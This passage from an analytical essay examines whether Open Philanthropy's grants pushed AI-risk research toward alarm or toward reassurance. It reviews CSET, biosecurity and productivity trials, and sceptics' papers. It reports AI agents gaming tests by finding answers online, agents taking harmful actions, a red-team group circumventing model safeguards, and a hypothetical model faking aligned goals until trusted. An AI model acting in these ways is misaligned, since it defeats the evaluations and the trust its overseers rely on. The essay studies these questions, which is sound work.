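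The silence is at most weak evidence of what CSET's authors believe. Researchers who thought AI was likely to kill everyone would probably find it hard to spend a year studying drone companies, so most of CSET's staff presumably don't think this, or think others are better placed to work on the problem. Their opinions may be informative, but they have not published them as checkable estimates.

Some of the work is alarming in another way. In December 2025, CSET reported that China is pursuing artificial general intelligence along several paths at once, which may well lead readers to conclude that the United States should hurry. Open Philanthropy feared exactly this single-minded pursuit of superiority in 2019, so such research would be an odd result if it had been steering CSET toward its own worries.

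Critics can accept all of this and still object that the ordinary work earns officials' trust, which the organisation or its alumni then use to argue for policies against extreme risks. The grant page gives this some support, since Open Philanthropy chose Matheny partly because defence and intelligence leaders respected him and partly because he was "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies". *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that he later urged Congress, as head of RAND, to require licences for advanced AI, and that his successor at CSET testified to the Senate about AI's long-term risks. Venkatasubramanian complained to Politico that this influence is "all kind of hidden", but this is unfair because Open Philanthropy had published its reasons four years earlier.

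CSET's defenders can reply that even a government unconcerned about existential risk would want research on export controls and talent policy. It would still need to know whether it can hire enough engineers, who makes the equipment for advanced chips and what the Chinese army is buying. Donors with other interests, including the defence contractor Leidos and the Smith Richardson Foundation, pay for the same research. Several of CSET's recommendations would also be strange for an organisation quietly trying to slow AI down. In January 2024, CSET researchers advised the Commerce Department not to restrict American companies that rent computing to Chinese customers. Lohn and Musser recommended more visas for AI researchers and wider access to large models for people who could not afford to train their own, both of which would probably speed AI up.

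Both accounts can be true, since a funder can pay for useful research and also hope that it makes officials more willing to listen on another subject. The count gives little sign that CSET used its reputation mainly to warn about catastrophe, though a single Senate hearing may matter more than thirty reports. But the critics' claim is about influence, and it holds only if the ordinary research is good enough for officials to trust.

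CSET may write more about the subject in the future. Toner, who became interim executive director in September 2025, wrote in the annual report that the center would expand its work on "the security and governance implications of progress at the frontier of AI".

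## Experiments that found little or no effect

An experiment on a specific danger is more informative than CSET's silence about catastrophe, because it can come out either way and leaves researchers less room for judgement than a forecaster has when choosing a probability. A null result paid for by Open Philanthropy would be a strong counterexample to the alarm charge. Three well-known experiments found that AI helped people little or not at all, but it isn't clear that Open Philanthropy funded any of them. It gave millions of dollars to the RAND Corporation, which ran the first, but nothing links that money to the study. The other two teams name no Open Philanthropy grant, so their trials are useful only as comparisons.

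### RAND's mock attackers

In 2023 RAND tested whether chatbots would help terrorists plan a biological attack. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the experiment, in which 12 teams of three researchers played the attackers in four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one randomly chosen team could use only the internet, and the other two could also use a language model. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with at most 80 hours of work per member.

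Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored the plans separately, then met for two days to debate the highest and lowest scores before settling on final ones. A plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its biology and security scores, so a low score on either lowered the result more than an ordinary average would. Scores of 9 and 1, for example, give 3 rather than 5.

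The internet-only teams averaged 3.52, and the teams with a model averaged 3.30. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan reached 7, the lowest "satisfactory" score.

Twelve teams is a small sample, and the published statistics imply a 95% interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points for the models' effect, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. But even an extra 0.8 points would have left the average plan at about 4.3, a score that still means a plan is full of flaws.

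A team's membership seemed to matter more than its access to a model. Mouton and colleagues added three teams outside the main comparison, all with access to a model. Two of them, whose members knew little about biology or language models, came last and third from last among the 15 teams. The other team, whose members were skilled at getting around a model's safeguards, came first with a score of 5.24. But only four experts scored its plan, and the plan did not go through the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar drop would put the team below the best team in the main comparison, which scored 5.11. Mouton and colleagues credit the team's success mainly to careful reading of published research, not to the model.

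RAND attributes the study's funding to "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations" and names no donor. Open Philanthropy was one of those supporters. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* lists a $5.5 million gift in April 2023, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* lists a $10.5 million gift that October. Matheny, by then RAND's president, put part of each into a research fund on emerging technology and security. It is unknown whether the study drew on that fund. The head of RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center oversaw the portfolio that included the study, and Open Philanthropy later gave $6 million that Matheny allocated to the same centre. Open Philanthropy's tie to the study is therefore closest to general support.

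RAND had a financial reason not to disappoint this donor. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation* counts $39.3 million from Good Ventures in tax filings for 2023 and 2024, more than ten times the amount from any other grantmaker, though the count leaves out government contracts. Matheny favoured licences for advanced AI, and Mouton and colleagues thank him for stressing the importance of research on AI and biological risks. Their result gave him no new evidence that existing models were dangerous.

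### RAND's more worried paper

Brent and McKelvey (2025) reached a very different conclusion in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which RAND published in December 2025. They argued that AI models could already guide motivated users toward developing biological weapons. They questioned three models from 2024 about laboratory work with viruses and judged the guidance accurate. They also argued that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they count on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to put into words, and laboratory work's dependence on it is a common reason for doubting that such guidance matters. Brent and McKelvey argued that models can nonetheless describe in words what a technical project needs to succeed.

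The models were about a year newer than those in the first study, but the two studies also measured different things. Mouton and colleagues compared people who had a model with people who had only the internet. Brent and McKelvey had no comparison group and did not test whether a beginner could follow the instructions. A model that accurately repeated the published literature would alarm them, but in the 2024 study it would give people no advantage over those with only the internet. Both findings could therefore be right. The argument about tacit knowledge also does little to undermine the earlier study, which scored written plans and involved no laboratory work.

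A third RAND study, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (2025), was more tentative. Persaud, Lee and colleagues, again including McKelvey, found that a model could give relevant instructions for common laboratory procedures, but they wanted a more rigorous check of the software they had used to grade the answers.

The funder's money does not explain the change of tone. Good Ventures says it gave RAND another $2.5 million in May 2025, weeks before Brent and McKelvey posted a first version of their paper, which was probably too late to affect it. Larger gifts came before the reassuring study.

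### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which participants did physical laboratory work, which neither of RAND's main studies asked anyone to do. This is the trial whose outcome FRI's forecasters failed to predict. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus, using harmless materials. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and versions of the leading Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI models without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

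The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four did so with language models (5.2%) and five with the internet alone (6.6%).

Hong and colleagues thank three funders: the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies; Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity grantmaker; and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. They do not list a grant from Open Philanthropy, but the acknowledgement does not show where Sentinel Bio got the money it gave. Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the study's design.

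So few people finished that the main result is close to uninformative. The team had planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. There were only nine successes in total, and two more in the group with models would have put that group ahead. With completion this rare, if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

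Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They did this after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. They estimated that language models multiplied a novice's chance of completing a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 in 100 novices can do a task with the internet alone, the central estimate is that 14 would succeed with a chatbot, but anything from 7 to 26 is plausible. Chatbots might therefore hinder novices, make no difference or more than double the number who succeed. A tenfold increase is very unlikely, at least for models from mid-2025.

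Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat, so it is fair to say that this trial found little effect, but not that it found none. In growing cells, one of the central tasks, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the people with models completed the step.

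The trial gave mixed evidence on how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that beginners learn this work better from watching than from reading. But more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the team had expected to be hard without a mentor. That fits Brent and McKelvey's view that tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than people assume.

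Real attackers would have a harder time in some ways, since the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to combine the steps into one project. But real attackers might be better at using AI. The participants had four hours of training with language models, and 40% of those given the models never uploaded an image to them.

### Programmers who slowed down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they already worked on. The trial randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools, and tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The confidence interval, from 2% to 39% longer, just excludes zero, so this is not strictly a null result. The trial concerned the pace of AI rather than its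 dangers, although METR studies the subject partly because AI that speeds up programmers could also speed up AI research.

| Forecast or measurement | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured, early 2025 | 19% more (2% to 39% more) |
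| Measured from August 2025, returning developers | 18% less (38% less to 9% more) |
| Measured from August 2025, new developers | 4% less (15% less to 9% more) |

The developers still thought AI had saved them time after it had slowed them down, which is a good reason to distrust surveys on the subject. Becker and colleagues found several likely causes of the slowdown. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and knew them very well, so AI had less to add. The projects were large, averaging more than a million lines of code, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues warned that people starting new projects or working with unfamiliar code might well see a speed-up.

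The paper names no funder. METR thanks a long list of supporters, including the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation. The list doesn't include Open Philanthropy, but it ends with "many others". There were also personal ties to Open Philanthropy. METR's page *Holden Karnofsky* describes him as an unpaid adviser while he was still at Open Philanthropy, and Cotra was one of the trial's many reviewers. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has acknowledged other conflicting incentives. AI companies give METR free access to models and some of their employees donate to it, though these companies are unlikely to have wanted the trial to find a slowdown.

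METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that both groups seemed to work faster with AI, though both confidence intervals include no effect. METR calls these data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the change. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants chose not to submit some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers more selective. It thinks the true speed-up is likely to be larger than the measured one and is redesigning the study.

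*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing tasks and people. The correction raises the estimated overall speed-up from 6% to about 20%, but its author deliberately chose values that lean high, so 20% is not a best guess.

### Publicity and shelf life

RAND announced its null result on X on 25 January 2024, in a post that DailyAI reproduces. If it had wanted to spread alarm, it could have stopped at its 2023 preliminary report, in which it said that AI could generate concerning text and left the effect on real attacks to future research, according to the copy of the report's summary in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*.

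METR also publicised its slowdown finding, presenting the trial to donors in *Why donate?* as one of its achievements, alongside a pilot assessment of whether AI agents could go rogue inside AI companies. The original result is more widely known than the follow-up. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) recalls that the first study was "all over the place", but its author came across the February update only later. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review from August, still describes the original developers' estimate as "essentially unchanged" after the second experiment, although the estimate had changed from 19% slower to 18% faster.

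Hong and colleagues registered their trial before it began, so outsiders could have noticed if the results had never appeared. Their advisory board also considered whether publishing might be dangerous. That danger would have been greater if the chatbots had helped a great deal, so this kind of caution may hold back alarming results more often than reassuring ones, which is the opposite of the bias the critics suspect. But these studies were all published, so they cannot show how many others went unpublished.

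Null results about AI also go out of date quickly. RAND tested models from the summer of 2023 and published in January 2024. OpenAI released GPT-5 six weeks into the eight-week laboratory trial, whose results appeared six months after it ended. METR reported a slowdown, and about seven months later believed that developers were probably faster with AI. A positive result usually lasts longer, because if an old model helped people, a newer one probably will too, unless its developer has added better safeguards. Mouton warned that future models might succeed where those of 2023 had failed. Open Philanthropy was mainly worried about future systems, so it could have accepted all three results without changing its mind. The XPT superforecasters' forecast of 0.38% was a more direct challenge, because it covered every AI system built before 2100.

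## Funded scholars who dispute the case for AI risk

Some scholars have disputed the reasoning behind worries about future AI systems, whereas null results concern the systems of their day. David Thorstad did so at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (GPI), and Katja Grace at AI Impacts, a small research group, while Open Philanthropy was giving both organizations general support. Open Philanthropy also funded Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who doubt that AI threatens human existence, but for work on testing AI agents.

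### A fellowship at Oxford

GPI studies how people and institutions can do the most good. Open Philanthropy lists six general support grants to GPI, totaling $17.6 million. Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (2020)* dates the second grant, for $3.3 million, to April 2020. Open Philanthropy says GPI planned to spend that money on more early-career research fellows in philosophy or economics.

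Thorstad took such a post the same year. He recalls in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast Into AI Safety, that part of the job was to work on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. The grant probably helped pay for his post, but it did not determine his research questions. He was one of the outside reviewers of Carlsmith's report and gave by far the lowest estimate of the risk.

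He wrote three papers at GPI that challenged ideas behind Open Philanthropy's spending on AI. GPI published them in its working paper series, and two later appeared in philosophy journals. By September 2023 he was an assistant professor at Vanderbilt, according to the university's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023). A fellow on a temporary contract has more reason than a tenured professor to avoid annoying a donor, so his case is a fairly good test of whether GPI's researchers felt free to disagree.

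### Whether AI could improve itself explosively

According to the singularity hypothesis, AI that can improve its own intelligence will do so faster and faster, until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and controls humanity's future. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes that this accelerating growth would follow.

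Exponential growth is usually too slow to produce an intelligence explosion. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years if intelligence doubles every two years. Most defenders of the idea therefore assume that the growth rate itself keeps rising. In a model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad compares this to a 1960 model that predicted an infinite human population by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

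Thorstad expects improvements to AI to become harder to find, as discoveries have in other fields. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish get caught first. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept doubling the capacity of chips every two years only by putting far more money and people into the work. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem itself. He writes that even a small decline in productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

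He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of an algorithm without limit but cannot speed up the last tenth, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Computer scientists have worked on some basic processes, such as search, for so long that there may be little left to gain.

The best reply to the first argument is that growth can be explosive even though ideas get harder to find, if they don't get harder too quickly. As Thorstad acknowledges, Davidson and others already include diminishing returns in their models. When AI does the research, every improvement also increases the supply of research. Suppose that doubling AI's ability doubles the research it can do in a month, and that the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and ability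 grows a thousandfold in under four years. If each needs three times as much, the same growth takes more than a century.

Thorstad's own example of chips points toward explosive growth. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity means that each doubling needed only about 15% more research than the one before. This doesn't establish the hypothesis, because doubling chip capacity is not the same as doubling intelligence. The calculation also assumes that AI's research never has to wait for experiments, factories or electricity, so bottlenecks are the stronger part of Thorstad's case. In an online discussion of the paper, Thorstad said that defenders of the hypothesis could do without sustained growth only by supposing one or a few sudden leaps, which would mean giving up the appeal to self-improvement.

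If Thorstad is right, his paper rules out one route to AI catastrophe but leaves others open. Carlsmith's argument, for example, requires systems that outperform the best humans at work that brings real power, which is far short of a thousandfold advantage. The paper still challenges Open Philanthropy's priorities, because Thorstad writes that the singularity hypothesis contributed to a large shift of charitable giving from global health toward preventing disasters such as an AI catastrophe.

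### Why a higher risk might make prevention less valuable

In his other argument, Thorstad assumes for the sake of argument that the high risk estimates are correct and considers what follows from them. He first made this argument in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and developed it in *High risk, low reward*. It covers every existential risk, including AI.

He begins with a simple model by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which each century that humanity survives is worth v, every century carries the same risk of extinction r, and nothing has value after extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries like ours, while at 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand.

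If someone lowers this century's risk, r, by a fraction f, they save humanity with probability f × r. If humanity survives, this century and everything expected afterwards are together worth v/r. The expected gain is therefore f × v, which doesn't depend on the risk. Halving a 20% risk is worth as much as halving a 2% risk, and both are worth half the value of a century. A higher risk makes the intervention more likely to save humanity, but it also means that something else will probably destroy humanity soon afterwards.

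Thorstad then relaxes the assumptions. The table shows the value of cutting the risk by a tenth, measured in centuries as valuable as the present one. The last row applies his formula to an example in which the risk falls to 0.1% per century after this century.

| Assumption | Risk this century is 20% | Risk this century is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Each century is worth more than the last, growing linearly | 0.5 | 50 |
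| The value of a century grows with the square of time | 4.5 | 49,950 |
| The cut applies to every future century | 0.56 | 56 |
| Risk falls to 0.1% after this century | 20 | 0.2 |

In the three middle rows, people who think the risk is high should value prevention less than people who think it is low. Only the last row reverses this. It represents what Thorstad, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, calls the time of perils, a period in which humanity has acquired the means to destroy itself before learning to control them, and will be much safer if it survives it.

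Thorstad agrees that this is the strongest reply to his argument, but he argues that the evidence for it is poor. People worried about AI have a particular reason to believe it. If researchers learn to build advanced AI safely, the danger from AI may largely be over, and safe AI could help guard against other dangers. For the reply to work, though, risk has to fall very far and stay low for a very long time. If risk fell only to 5% a century, the value in the last row would drop from 20 centuries to 0.4.

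Thorstad disputes the claim that preventing extinction has astronomical value, but allows that it may still be worthwhile. Lowering the risk of extinction from 20% to 18% would save, in expectation, about 160 million of the eight billion people now alive, and a donor could think that well worth paying for without considering the far future. The argument is also no reason to think that the risk from AI is low.

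### The gaps that Grace found

Grace (2022) questions the risk itself in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She divides the usual argument into three claims: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be terrible for people, and the systems will be able to take control. She published it on 31 August, two months after AI Impacts received $364,893 in general support from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy lists six grants to AI Impacts, totaling about $1.5 million.

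On the first claim, Grace thinks that people use "goal-directed" for two things. A perfect maximiser of some outcome would try to control everything that might help bring it about. But a system can reliably tidy a house without looking for new ways to make houses tidier or trying to take over the cleaning industry. If maximisers are as hard to control as proponents of the argument claim, customers have a reason to buy something less single-minded. She observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

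Grace objects to the second claim by arguing that slightly wrong goals might be good enough. People's values also differ, and few people consider it a catastrophe when somebody else's prevail. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving a single component, such as boredom, out of an AI's values could ruin the future. Grace compares this to saying that human faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. AI systems that learned faces from photographs do not leave out noses, so AI that learns values from examples might not leave out important components either.

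Grace doubts the third claim because human power comes mostly from accumulated knowledge and cooperation. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann among them. She concludes that we should not expect an AI somewhat cleverer than one person to outdo a whole society. She adds that the same three-part argument, applied to corporations, would seem to show that they will destroy the world. If corporations are safe because they are made of people, or because they are not clever enough, the argument about AI needs to include that condition.

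Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply to Grace point by point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They argue that earlier work had already answered her objections or that a slightly different version of the case for AI risk avoids them. They also argue that current methods of giving AI the right goals are probably inadequate.

The comparison with faces has the most serious weakness. An AI can learn exactly what people value without caring about it, just as a con artist may understand a victim very well. Grace herself mentions that a system might understand its situation and pretend to have the intended goals until people trusted it, in which case its real goals could be almost anything. Her optimism about small errors depends on developers avoiding such systems, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether they will.

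The comparison with corporations is a better reason to want a more careful argument than to feel safe. Corporations need employees, who can refuse to cooperate or report them, while AI systems could do the same work without any. A commenter on her post made a similar point about her hope that people with AI tools would keep up with independent AI systems. If AI becomes better than people, the commenter argued, an AI using those tools will beat a person using them.

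Grace imagined that customers might mostly want systems like the GPT and DALL-E models of 2022, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything in the world. That future already looks less likely, because companies have since built agents that write software, browse the web and deal with customers. These agents are still far from the perfect maximisers of her first objection.

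Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was "a reasonable concern", but she did not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. Open Philanthropy's leaders could have accepted that, since they had never claimed catastrophe was overwhelmingly likely. Her post was a much bigger challenge to people like Yudkowsky.

AI Impacts also surveys researchers who publish at leading machine learning conferences. Their median probability that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad has been about 5%, one of the figures that people most often cite as alarming. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* records a project grant of $345,000 for this work in August 2023. The funder paid in advance for a survey about dangers that concerned it, but it did not choose the thousands of researchers who answered. Thorstad cites the group's 2016 survey in his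 paper on the singularity and notes that the answers depended somewhat on how the questions were framed.

### Hadshar's review of the evidence

Rose Hadshar, who compared the XPT's forecasts with Cotra's assumptions, also wrote *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) at AI Impacts. It covers the evidence for the danger that Carlsmith described. The review lists no funder, so its closest tie to Open Philanthropy is the general support that Open Philanthropy gave AI Impacts, which included another $620,000 that year.

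The evidence was strongest for specification gaming, in which an AI satisfies the literal wording of its goal but not the intent. OpenAI rewarded an AI for hitting targets along a boat race course, and it learned to go round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because that earned more points than finishing. Harm also occurred outside games. A health-care system from 2019 used the cost of treatment to predict who needed care. Hospitals spent less on Black patients because of unequal access, so the system rated those patients as healthier than they were.

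Evidence for the other steps was weaker. An AI might learn a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it afterwards. One system was trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and it still went to that corner when researchers moved the cheese. But Hadshar found no case of this causing real harm, and nobody could look inside such a system to check whether it had a goal. For power-seeking, she found strong theoretical arguments and formal proofs, but no convincing example of an AI seeking power in the real world.

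She called the evidence "concerning but inconclusive", and thought it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk was large or that it did not exist. She also wrote that being unable to rule out the risk was a cause for serious concern. Someone who thinks that people who warn of a danger should have to prove it would conclude from the same evidence that serious concern is not warranted.

Hadshar's review may express more concern about AI risk because of the experts she chose. She interviewed six researchers who all worked on existential risk, and no sceptics. She said that she lacked the resources for a representative sample and wanted people who knew the evidence. Even so, most of the six considered the evidence at least somewhat speculative. One said that the best objection heard from clever people was that this kind of evidence is weaker than governments normally require for expensive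 policies, and agreed that it is weak.

### What Princeton's money was for

Narayanan and Kapoor are more prominent sceptics than any of these authors. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", they compare AI to electricity and reject the view that it is something like a separate species. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) introduces the essay as a challenge to the idea that AI is an existential threat.

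Open Philanthropy did fund their work on evaluating AI agents. It says it recommended $863,143 to Princeton for a project led by Narayanan to build a test of how well AI can do AI research and development. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which Narayanan co-authored, acknowledges Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and two Princeton programmes, but does not specify which grant paid for the leaderboard.

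For the leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues ran AI agents 21,730 times on nine existing tests of coding, science, web browsing and customer service. Several results temper claims about what agents can do. More reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. On two of the science tests, agents misused a tool at least once in almost every run. However, in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three tests, the agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, so their scores may understate their ability.

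Other results are relevant to concerns about AI. In eight cases, agents found a test's answers online, which is a clear example of the specification gaming that Hadshar described. Agents also took actions that would be disastrous in real use, such as booking flights with the wrong credit card.

The Princeton grant paid for a test of AI agents. Open Philanthropy had invited proposals for tests of agents on consequential tasks, and a good test is equally useful to people who fear AI and people who don't. Open Philanthropy had a particular reason to want this one, since AI that can do AI research might set off rapid self-improvement. The grant was not for the essay "AI as Normal Technology", which argues for a conclusion, so it would be wrong to list the essay as research that Open Philanthropy funded. The grant does show that Open Philanthropy would pay a sceptic for technical work it wanted,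 which is some evidence that it did not choose grantees by opinion.

### Dissent and the budget

Of these scholars, Thorstad is the best counterexample to the claim that grantees have to endorse their funder's concerns. He attacked the reasoning behind Open Philanthropy's priorities while holding a post that its money probably helped fund, and his institute published the work. Grace and Hadshar were free to point out weaknesses in the case for AI risk, but both still thought the risk deserved attention, so their work is weaker evidence of how much disagreement was acceptable.

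Open Philanthropy supported GPI and AI Impacts in general, not sceptical research specifically, and some of their researchers turned out to have doubts. GPI deserves at least as much credit for Thorstad's freedom as the funder does. His three papers don't show how Open Philanthropy divides its budget between people who expect disaster and people who don't, since he could have written them whether sceptics received 1% of the money or half of it. They also don't show whether dissent made later grants harder to get.

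## The opposite charge: that the money paid for reassurance

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI thinks Open Philanthropy biased people toward too little worry about AI. In December 2025 he argued that, until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the organisation in effect believed AGI was about 30 years away and the chance of AI ruining humanity was 10% or less. In his view, grantees and forecasters also learned that Open Philanthropy welcomed disagreement only from people who thought the danger was smaller or further off.

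If he is right, several works that people cite in Open Philanthropy's defence are weak evidence of its openness. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% and Cotra's estimate of 2050 do not show that it tolerated unwelcome results if it already agreed with them. They would still be evidence against the charge that it paid for alarm, since a funder that preferred low estimates would have had little reason to pay for exaggeration.

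### A test for insiders

Yudkowsky set out the argument in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* and invited people with inside knowledge of the organisation to refute it. He gave Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports as examples of its thinking, and attributed Carlsmith's low estimate of AI risk to the multiple-stage fallacy. He also recalled that Open Philanthropy staff had told him in person that the two reports represented the organisation's view, and that MIRI should expect its funding to be decided on roughly those premises.

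He wanted evidence that, before ChatGPT, people who expected AI sooner or thought ruin more likely had controlled substantial amounts of money, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. He would not accept evidence that staff had argued freely among themselves, or a public statement that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compared such a statement to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing, just as others start to look for the lifeboats, that his expert analysis gives a 10% chance that the ship will sink within a week.

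One reply came from a researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group that Open Philanthropy funded. The researcher conceded that if one had to ascribe beliefs to Open Philanthropy as a whole around 2020, a median timeline of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin would be reasonable, though it would leave out a lot of detail. But the researcher did not remember Open Philanthropy trying to promote those beliefs, and thought they had made little difference to its grants for technical research.

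### Which futures the grants were for

Karnofsky, who oversaw the work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, also replied. He now thinks transformative AI is more likely than not by 2036, and even by about 2031, so he accepted that his old timelines might count as bad, but he disputed that they had led to bad decisions. He had considered anything from 10% to 50% a reasonable probability for 2036, and even that range "felt like plenty to motivate urgent action". He compared himself to a trader who needs to know whether to buy a stock and how to hedge, but doesn't need a perfect forecast of its price.

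He said he had spent significant time considering what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only ten, five or three years. He also thought following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made things worse. Many of them wanted more money for technical research and less for policy, and some wanted to fund nearly anything that could plausibly absorb money.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, went further. He had the sense that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding had been for scenarios with shorter timelines and more risk than the views Yudkowsky ascribed to it. He said many of its staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios. For example, if a funder gives AI a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and a grant would do ten times as much good in that case, the early scenario contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the grant's expected value. The later scenario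 contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so more than half of the value comes from a case the funder thinks is unlikely.

Karnofsky's 2016 essay, which Shlegeris cited, supports this, because its case for giving AI such high priority depended on the 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. The essay shows that short timelines affected the size of the programme, but it doesn't show how staff chose between grants. Shlegeris relied mostly on his own impressions for that.

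Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He thought that papers tend to do more harm than good when their funder has told researchers that AI is probably far off and probably won't kill everyone, but that it would like some papers just in case. Shlegeris called this a poor model of how Open Philanthropy's staff thought. Rob Bensinger, who works on MIRI's communications, has also criticised Open Philanthropy, but he thought, with high uncertainty, that effective altruism's overall effect on AI risk was probably positive.

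Shlegeris's defence also partly supports the critics who say the money paid for alarm. If Open Philanthropy directed most of its AI safety money at the most dangerous scenarios, the research it funded would focus on danger even if every grantee reported honestly. The alarm charge depends on such a bias in the choice of topics, but the bias alone would not prove the charge.

### Whether grantees said what the funder wanted to hear

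Yudkowsky argued that research would drift toward the funder's opinions because the funder selects people who suit it and because researchers know "implicitly where their bread is buttered". He did not estimate how much each effect contributed, but thought that together they could lead superforecasters hired by a funder to give AI a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

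That example has two factual problems. The figure seems to come from the XPT, which Open Philanthropy did not fund. The superforecasters' probability there was 2.3%, which was still far too low.

Another commenter thought the superforecasters' estimates of training costs were far too low to be explained by a wish to agree with the funder, or by the funder picking forecasters who agreed with it. Their median forecasts for the most expensive training run were $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050, whereas Cotra had assumed a $1 billion run in 2025. The commenter's simpler explanation was that nearly everyone outside the field underestimated AI.

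The forecasts that Steinhardt commissioned were also far too low, which fits this explanation. The commenter concluded that Open Philanthropy had not paid for them because they were not in its list of AI grants. Steinhardt replied that it had paid, and guessed that the money had gone straight to Hypermind and so was not listed as a grant to him. Forecasts were too low both with and without Open Philanthropy's money, so the money probably did not cause the error.

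Yudkowsky replied that Open Philanthropy wanted a show of disagreement, and that forecasters might have sensed which kind it would like. He called this "we need two Stalins" criticism, after the critic who tells a dictator only that the country needs more of him. On this theory, an organisation that already gave moderate estimates would like to hear that even these were too high. The commenter pointed out that one could just as easily invent the opposite theory, that the funder wants forecasters to be more extreme than itself so that it looks moderate.

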